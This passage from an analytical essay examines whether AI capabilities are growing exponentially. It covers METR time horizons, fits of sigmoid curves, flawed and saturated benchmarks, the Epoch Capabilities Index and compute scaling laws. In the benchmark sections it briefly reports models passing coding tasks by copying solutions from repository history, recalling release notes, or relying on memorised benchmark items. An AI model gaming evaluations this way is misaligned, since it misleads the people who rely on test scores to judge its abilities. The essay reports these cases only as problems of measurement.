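They also offered an explanation. In their view, larger models and more data drove the early growth, until the cost of scaling became prohibitive and this source of progress levelled off. Then OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, introduced training in step-by-step reasoning, and rapid gains from reasoning kept the total rising. Their second model multiplies the two sources:

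h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability are each a function of a model's release date, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. When both functions are sigmoids, the fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

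Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces) for the two components. The table gives the mean squared error of every fit. The square root of that number is the fit's typical error, evidently in minutes.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
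| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, splines | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues call continued exponential improvement plausible and present their own account as an alternative deserving equal consideration. They also warn that the models' errors cannot be compared fairly, because the models have different numbers of parameters, were fitted in different ways and were not tested on new data. The argument therefore depends on how much we can conclude from the table and how well the fits have matched later data.

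### Testing the sigmoid

Measuring errors in minutes favours whichever curve passes closest to the newest models. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes when the measured value is 4, the squared error is 16. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose measured horizon is 2 hours 42 minutes, adds about 260. On a logarithmic scale, the miss on GPT-4 counts about fifty times as much as the miss on the newer model.

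The single sigmoid, which has three adjustable parameters, is therefore in effect fitted to the eight models released between September 2024 and November 2025. METR fitted its line to minimise logarithmic errors, so comparing errors in minutes puts the line at a disadvantage. Using minutes can be justified if the question is how many more minutes of work each model can do. But it gives the older models very little weight, which discards most of the evidence about whether the growth rate has changed.

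The table's ranking also appears to reflect fitting methods as much as curve shapes. The model with two exponentials turns into METR's single exponential when γ₂ is set close to zero, so it should never fit worse if both are fitted to the same target, yet its error is eight times as large. Similarly, the model with two sigmoids can reproduce the single sigmoid but has seven times its error. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, but fitted the single sigmoid directly to the horizons. The poor score of the two-exponential model is therefore weak evidence against exponential growth.

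Later models provide a better test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives horizons on METR's original tasks of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A curve that passes between them is at about 1 hour 40 minutes in early June. Its ceiling is twice its level at the inflection point, or roughly 3 hours 20 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 appeared in November 2025, the same month as the newest model in the preprint. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizon on the original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes, about 45% above the ceiling. METR had published that estimate before the preprint came out, but it was too imprecise to refute the curve by itself. Its upper limit was more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data.

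The curve became much harder to defend with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours on the revised tasks. Those tasks had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by a factor of 1.6. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same factor brings it to a little over 5 hours, which is at the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. If the best models of November 2026 can handle a 40-hour working week, their horizon is nearly eight times the adjusted ceiling. An inflection point in June 2025 would then be plausible only if the new suite inflated horizons by a further factor of nearly eight.

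The model with two sigmoids allows more growth, but probably not enough. Extending METR's original trend from GPT-5, with a doubling every seven months, gives a time horizon of six to seven hours in July 2026. The bracket that contains reasoning can at most double after its inflection point, and base ability should by then have been close to its own limit. The final ceiling is therefore around 13 hours on the original tasks, about a third of a working week. The comparison again involves different task suites, and the working-week figure comes from a press report, so it is evidence against the fitted ceiling but not an exact measure of the error.

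A version of the preprint appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 under the blunter title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still claims that the inflection point has already passed, and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. It doesn't mention a refit to newer models or a reply to criticism. A refit would probably produce another sigmoid with a later inflection point, as happened with the fits to Sandberg's simulated epidemic when more cases came in.

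### Successive S-curves

The idea behind the two-part model can survive the failure of its dates. Progress may consist of a series of technologies, each of which takes off, matures and levels off. The total can then keep growing for as long as new technologies arrive, and it flattens when they stop. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simple version, in which capability is the product of k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced at a distance α:

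f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Before the first inflection point, every factor grows like eˣ, so the product grows like eᵏˣ. Between the first and the last, it is roughly

exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

and after the last it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. Ge and colleagues describe the middle phase as continued exponential progress with a shrinking base. On a logarithmic chart it is a parabola that bends downwards.

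The growth rate of the product makes this easier to see. It is the sum of the growth rates of the factors:

σ(α − x) + σ(2α − x) + … + σ(kα − x)

Each term is close to 1 well before its technology's inflection point and close to 0 well after it. The total therefore starts near k and falls by about 1 each time a technology matures. With three technologies and an initial doubling time of four months, the doubling time lengthens to about six months, then to twelve, and then growth stops. The doubling time never shortens, even if the technologies mature at different speeds, because the growth rate of every sigmoid falls from the start.

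METR measured an acceleration. Greenblatt's estimates of the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's own later estimates are shorter still. The kind of progress the theorem describes would have visibly slowed by now.

The two-part model that Ge and colleagues fitted allows acceleration because it contains the expression 1 + γ₂ · reasoning. While reasoning is weak, that expression is close to 1 and adds nothing to growth. As reasoning improves, its growth adds to that of the base, so a new technology can speed up the total for a time. This pattern fits the history since o1-preview better than the theorem does.

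The remaining claim is about breakthroughs, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can show whether to expect another one as large as reasoning. The claim is weakened because anyone can explain continued growth after the fact by adding another S-curve, but researchers can test it by measuring the components separately. For example, if base ability levelled off after late 2024, new models should have improved little when tested with their reasoning switched off.

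Jonas Moss reached a more neutral result in a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, published on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. He found that four shapes of trajectory fitted about equally well, and he wrote in the post's title that the data "can't distinguish between trajectories". Ge and colleagues also concede that data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or an exponential. A good fit to past horizons is therefore a poor reason to prefer one of these shapes, whether the curve bends down, runs straight or bends up.

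### When equal multiples are unequal gains

All these studies take the horizon as given and differ on how it changes over time. Nguyen and Fithian instead examined how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for an AI. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Their model assigns each task a hidden difficulty, which depends partly on the human time, through a flexible curve fitted to the data, and partly on the family of similar tasks it belongs to.

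To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the model on four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every group. Their model predicted better than METR's kind of model on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from six GPT-4-era systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

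The flat stretch helps explain why the time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4 when METR changed its tasks. Where difficulty hardly depends on task length, a small change in measured ability changes the time horizon a lot. The same sensitivity affects estimates of acceleration that start from models in this range, but not the later rise from 3 hours to 12, because human completion time tracks difficulty well there.

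Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's straight line is therefore a good record of steady growth in ability on its tasks, even where the values in minutes are inaccurate. This is evidence against a slowdown up to the spring of 2026, when their data end, and it does not depend on treating every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step.

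Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance for difficulty to keep rising evenly with length beyond the 30 hours their data cover. If 400-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 40-hour ones, the horizon will rise sharply without any acceleration in ability. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere in that range, the horizon will stall even though ability keeps growing at the same pace. The lengths of the tasks METR added in November 2026 are also estimates, and errors in how long the tasks take humans could produce either effect. Plotting ability alongside the horizon would help distinguish a real slowdown from a steep rise in task difficulty.

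### Success half the time

Many critics find METR's 50% bar too low. *The latest AI scaling graph*, published in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter in May 2025, praises the care that went into METR's problems but calls the chart's premise flawed. It objects to measuring a problem's difficulty by how long an expert needs to solve it, and to rating an AI system by the solving time at which it gets half the problems right. One of the problems, a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

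The objection to using human time as a measure of difficulty is now somewhat weaker for software tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time strongly predicts difficulty outside the flat stretch. The objection is better supported for other kinds of work. They cite METR's own finding that human time hardly predicted AI success on video understanding, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found it a weak predictor across a broad range of work.

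Ord noted that METR's human testers succeeded no more than 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so they did no better than the bar set for the models. METR's task lengths also leave out the testers' failed attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for those failures, the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

An employer may still want to know what a system can do dependably, and METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. The figures below for the first three models come from METR's original tasks, as reported by tdo and The Decoder. The figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's February 2026 estimates on the revised tasks.

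| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 min | 37 s | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |

From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only a third. Models may have learned to solve harder tasks occasionally without becoming more reliable, but the difference could also be an artefact of METR's method. In METR's formula, the ratio of the two horizons is 4^(1/β), where β is the steepness of the model's success curve. METR estimates β separately for each model, and a small drop, from 0.8 for GPT-5 to 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, roughly doubles the ratio.

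METR's Alexander Barry found that using a single β for all models predicts unseen results better than fitting a separate β for each, and Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on nearly all their measures. With a single β, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same for every model, so the two horizons double at exactly the same rate. The apparent stall in dependability during 2025 may therefore be mostly noise in the estimates of β.

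Over a longer period, the two horizons have grown at fairly similar rates, as even Witkin accepts. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every four and a half months and the 80% horizon about every five. A stricter success threshold therefore mostly delays when models reach a given task length. A 14-fold gap between the two horizons is just under four doublings, so at four months per doubling, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 15 months after the 50% horizon.

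The delay may be longer, because Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, which would add another 13 months. The reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian gives little sign of so large an error for recent systems. Their curves allow tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, but for those systems they are close to simpler curves. However, the simpler curves all share a single β, unlike the curves behind METR's published horizons, so the two results are not in direct conflict.

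The difference is larger still on real work. Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own research tasks. If that ratio stayed constant, horizons on real work would follow the same exponential about 20 months later. Naam argues that the ratio is growing. If so, the length of real tasks that AI completes reliably is increasing more slowly than METR's horizons, even if METR's trend stays exponential.

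## Benchmark scores near their maximum

Any percentage score must eventually flatten, even if ability keeps improving. Telling saturation apart from slowing ability therefore requires knowing the highest score a competent, honest test-taker could reach. On several leading benchmarks, that score turned out to be well below 100%.

### Equal steps, shrinking gains

Suppose a model answers half the questions on a test correctly, so its odds of a right answer are 1 to 1, and its ability then rises by one logit a year. A logit is a unit of log-odds, and gaining one multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The odds become 2.7 to 1 after one year, 7.4 to 1 after two, 20 to 1 after three and 55 to 1 after four. The table shows the resulting scores on a sound test and on one where 16% of the questions are too faulty for anyone to get right.

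| Year | Sound test | Gain in points | Test with 16% faulty questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 42% | – |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 61% | 19 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 74% | 13 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 80% | 6 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 82% | 2 |

The yearly gain in score shrinks by almost 90% on both tests, even though ability rises by the same amount every year. On the faulty test, scores also stop rising at 82%, which looks like a limit of the models because it seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

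The formula ln(score/(maximum − score)) converts scores back into logits, which undoes the flattening. But the result depends heavily on the maximum, which researchers often learn only when they recheck the questions.

### The maximum on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and must change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, much more slowly than it had earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark caused the slowdown.

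OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with the exact name "get_annotation", and others checked for extra features. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.

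The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so someone working only from the descriptions could expect to score at most about 84%. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in half a year is a gain of 0.35 logits if the maximum is 100%, but more than one logit if it is 84%, in which case the apparent slowdown may not have been real.

However, models sometimes passed problems that they should have failed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model recalled the software's release notes and used them to guess a parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the reference solution or the exact wording of some problems, so they had seen parts of the benchmark in training. Part of the six-point rise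 may therefore reflect memory, in which case coding ability improved less than the corrected figure suggests. The scores can't show whether progress in coding slowed during those months, and OpenAI has stopped reporting them.

### Scores above the honest maximum

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the share at 27.4%, and a separate review by software engineers put it at 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

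If every broken task were impossible, the maximum would be about 70%, ten points below the best score. But some of the broken tasks are too easy, because their tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Even if a model passed all of those, the other broken tasks would limit its score to between 75% and 77% unless it cheated. The best score is higher than that, so either the reviewers rejected some tasks that can be solved, or models had help that the task descriptions didn't give them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives evidence of such help. It reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

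Impossible tasks can therefore make progress appear to stall near the maximum score, while lax tests and leaked solutions can make scores rise faster than ability.

### An apparent barrier in mathematics

Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled more than a hundred runs by various models and found that 57% of the problems had been solved in at least one run. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Epoch AI concluded that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of models at the time.

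Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A repair in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The repair left 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 unchanged, the same share that models had been able to solve the previous autumn. The match may be a coincidence, since some errors may have been harmless, but some of the problems that models had failed to solve probably had wrong official answers.

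Tier 4 has since gone from very hard to nearly solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% for that model, released in September. The 98% is on a corrected set, for which Epoch AI repaired or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. If none of those 19 was solvable before, the highest possible score was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about three fifths of the sound problems. The corrections would then explain up to 22 of the 60 points gained between March and September, and better models would explain the rest.

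Epoch AI tests models on the 41 Tier 4 problems it has not published, so a score of 98% means the model failed one problem. With two failures, it would have scored 95%. That one problem changes the score by 0.7 logits, which would be most of a year's progress in the example above. The test can no longer measure how much better the next model is.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Ott and colleagues described plateaus on AI benchmarks in 2022 but gave no numerical test for saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes one and applies it to 60 text-based benchmarks. It defines a benchmark as saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. If the scores are indistinguishable but lower, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may raise scores again.

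Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the statistical uncertainty of that gap:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation (an index of at least 0.7) on 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

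That number depends heavily on how the index estimates sampling error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test with n questions as if it had only √n, which makes the scores look far noisier than they are. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, their method gives an index of 0.96, or very high saturation. The usual standard error gives 0.44, or moderate saturation. When they used the usual standard error for the whole sample, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same category. The index also takes the best observed score as the maximum, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. The 29 benchmarks barely separate the top models, but not all of them are nearly solved.

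Benchmarks more than five years old were more often highly saturated (55%) than those less than two years old (43%), but the difference was not statistically significant on its own. In a joint analysis of many properties, age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, though the formula for the saturation index itself gives tests with fewer questions a higher value. Open-ended tests resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to help either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate.

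Scores on older tests could be near their maximum because models have improved or because the test questions are in their training data. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes the saturation of reasoning tests to better models and probably also to training on the test questions. Such training can raise scores without a matching increase in ability, so top scores alone can't show how much models have improved.

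### Shorter lifetimes

Several recent benchmarks went from low scores to high ones within months.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13% (early 2025) | 45% (April 2026) | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% (October 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | 19 of 50 problems repaired or removed |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% | 80% (eight months later) | About 30% of tasks broken |
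| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 63% or 100% (September 2026) | Two ways of running the model |
| MirrorCode | – | 56% (two weeks after launch) | – |

Lee gives the scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions. Dan Hendrycks, MMLU's lead author, helped create it as a harder successor. It has gone longer than the other benchmarks without scores nearing the maximum.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026 and 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release in September. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions, and 99.9% with a harness that included OpenAI's features for managing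 the model's working memory. The lower score is the better one to compare with earlier models, because the higher one also reflects the change of software. It shows a very fast rise on a test that still has room for higher scores. The 99.9% score may be a better guide to what the model can do with good software around it.

FrontierMath scores rose faster than the benchmark's makers expected. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that in spring 2026, when the best score on the easier tiers was 50%, they thought the benchmark would saturate in the next year or two. Tier 4 was nearly saturated by September.

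### What a rise on a new test proves

A new test gives scores room to rise again, but its early scores are hard to interpret. Designers want questions that current models fail, so scores start near the bottom of the S-curve, where even steady progress soon looks like a sudden acceleration. Selecting questions this way can exaggerate the rise further. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 candidate questions, and the designers keep the 500 it happened to fail, it starts with a score of zero but would score about 50% on a second attempt without having improved. The effect is usually much smaller, because models tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same task, but it always makes early progress look faster.

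Benchmark designers also need answers that a program can mark, which makes the tasks suitable for reinforcement learning. A company can train a model on thousands of similar tasks without seeing the ones in the benchmark. The model's score will then rise faster than its ability to do work that is less like the benchmark.

FrontierMath allows a partial check for memorised answers, because OpenAI has access to some of the problems and Epoch AI withholds the rest. If that access helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the withheld ones. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 42% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are evidence against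 memorised answers, but not against training on similar problems, which would raise both scores.

Rebuilding a test from recent material is a stricter check. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because the model might have read about those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI made a new version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The model scored 39% on it, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by the Italian consultancy noze. Newer vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not account for all of the drop, but the perfect score on the old test didn't mean the model had mastered the skill.

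Classic reasoning tests had four properties: they used only text, they were easy to mark, each task took a few hours at most, and human experts could do them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this design obsolete and proposes dropping one of the four properties. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, drops the limit on task length. Models work on their own for weeks to rebuild existing programs, some with tens of thousands of lines of code. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model had already reached 56% two weeks after the launch. It also introduces EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and finds little evidence so far that they learn from experience.

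Other new tests don't require that experts can already do the tasks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). No solutions existed to leak, and computer-checked proofs leave little room for dispute about the scoring, so rising scores would be good evidence of progress. But some of the problems may be too hard for anyone to solve within the budget, so if scores level off at 20%, it will be hard to tell whether the models have stopped improving or the remaining problems are too hard.

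### The capabilities index since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index can keep rising when single benchmarks fill up, because harder ones then determine the scores of new models. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase of roughly 90%. A later calculation by Epoch AI gives 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and 6 for models without reasoning. The scores of individual models show how steady the recent growth has been:

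| Period | From | To | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | 3.8 | 3 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 | o1-mini (136.6) | GPT-5 (150) | 13.4 | 15 |
| August 2025 to September 2026 | GPT-5 (150) | GPT-6 Astra (166) | 16 | 15 |

Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives the score for GPT-6 Astra. If growth had halved after GPT-5, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 158. The 90% intervals for leading models of mid-2026 extend about three points either way, so the index would probably have shown a slowdown of that size. It would not have shown a small slowdown, or one that began in the summer of 2026.

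The size of the earlier acceleration is much less certain. The first row of the table gives a rate of only 3 points a year because it starts with GPT-4, while Epoch AI's rate of 8 uses data from as early as December 2021. Growth therefore either rose fivefold or nearly doubled, depending on the starting point. Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and the interval for GPT-4's score is wide, from 120.8 to 130.1. But even the lower end would imply growth of only about 7 points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, half the later rate, so random error in GPT-4's score can't explain the break.

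Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the break appears on other measures. It fits eight kinds of curve, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to early data and checks how well each predicts the following six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts for the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line, with no acceleration, gave the best forecasts for the fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML V2.

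### Did the tests produce the break?

Many new benchmarks also appeared in 2024, the same year as reasoning models. Most of these benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models were trained to have. As they came to dominate the top of the index, "general capability" came closer to meaning skill at such tasks. The faster growth would then be real, but narrower than the index's name suggests. Epoch AI also calculates the index for separate fields, and those scores show that the choice of tests matters. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate.

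A subtler problem is that the index's formula assumes scores rise with ability along curves of the same shape on every benchmark, differing only in position and steepness. If that is wrong, a point on the index can represent a different amount of improvement as one group of tests replaces another, and steady progress can appear to speed up at the changeover. METR's tasks could have the same weakness. The shortest are single steps, while the longer ones are chains of steps, on which small gains in accuracy compound. A single success curve fitted to both kinds could bend upwards when models move from the single steps to the chains, which also happened around 2024.

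If so, the agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI notes that the index and the logarithm of the time horizon were highly correlated until METR's suite ran out of hard tasks, but two measures with the same flaw would also be correlated. WeirdML V2, the one measure without a break, uses a single kind of task throughout.

Epoch AI explains the WeirdML V2 result differently. The test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. Both explanations fit the result. Testing old and new models on the same tasks, none of them trivial or impossible for either group, would help distinguish between the explanations, especially if the tasks were outside mathematics and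 programming. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

The same objection applies to the steady growth since 2024. If each new group of tests stretches the scale a little more, the index could keep rising by 15 points a year while growth in ability slows. This is possible but unlikely, because the stretching would have to increase at just the rate needed to offset the slowdown, for two years and through many changes of tests. The index therefore provides fairly strong evidence of a break in 2024 for mathematics and coding, but weak evidence for other work. It shows no sign up to September 2026 that growth has slowed since the break.

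## What each gain costs in compute and money

AI capability has recently risen by a roughly constant amount each year, while the cost has multiplied rapidly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since late 2024. If companies can't keep multiplying their spending, capability will grow more slowly unless better methods make up the difference. High running costs could mainly limit how much work AI does, because employers have little use for a capable system that costs more than a person.

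### Scaling laws

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. Researchers have found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of its training compute:

error = E₀ + k · C^(−α)

C is compute, k and α are constants fitted to the data, and E₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Halving the rest of the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. If α is 0.1, each halving multiplies the compute needed by 1,024.

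Returns to compute therefore diminish from the start, but progress need not slow. With the same α, increasing compute fivefold each year cuts the removable error by 15% a year for as long as the growth lasts. If a company instead adds the same number of chips each year, its compute doubles in the first year, grows by half in the second and by a third in the third, so its progress slows quickly.

Predicting text differs from completing tasks. But suppose a model's error rate per step also fell as a power of compute. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete, so that length would rise as a power of compute. For the time horizon to grow exponentially at a steady rate, compute or something that substitutes for it would then have to do the same.

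### What happens if compute grows more slowly

The main substitute is algorithmic progress, which gives the same capability for less compute. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of compute times efficiency:

capability = a + b · log(compute × efficiency)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, their product grows 15-fold. If compute growth then drops to 1.5-fold, the product grows 4.5-fold, and capability grows at 56% of its former pace (log 4.5 / log 15). The last column of the table applies this slowdown to a time horizon that had been doubling every four months.

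| Efficiency growth per year | Compute growth per year | Pace after the slowdown | Doubling time after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | From 5-fold to 1.5-fold | 56% | 7.2 months |
| 6-fold | From 5-fold to 1.5-fold | 65% | 6.2 months |
| 3-fold | From 5-fold to none | 41% | 9.9 months |
| 6-fold | From 5-fold to none | 53% | 7.6 months |

In this example, progress would continue at 41% of its old pace even if compute stopped growing, so a chip shortage would slow it but not stop it. This assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate without growth in compute.

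*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms lower prices 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. It also cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but attribute 2,700-fold of it to changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining changes improved efficiency only 2.6-fold over 11 years, or about 9% a year. If that is right, most of the measured algorithmic progress depended on models also growing, and progress would slow if they stopped.

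### When better methods also need compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the two in another way. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments use compute. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A, while efficiency improves at a rate that depends on experimental compute E:

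Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

β is positive, so proportional improvements become harder to find as methods get better. After some months of adjustment, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, and F is a power law, the time horizon grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute.

Cutting compute growth from fivefold to 1.5-fold then leaves 25% of the former pace (log 1.5 / log 5), not 56%, so a four-month doubling time becomes 16 months. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which progress depends partly on the number of researchers. In that version, halving compute growth slows time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Both versions exclude runaway progress in which AI does the research without needing more chips.

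To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained in nearly the same way. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The slope was about 0.45, so each doubling of the horizon took 4.6 times as much effective compute (compute times efficiency). The lines flattened somewhat at the top, but less so after a correction for the amount of data each model was trained on. Two families are not much evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues don't call it decisive.

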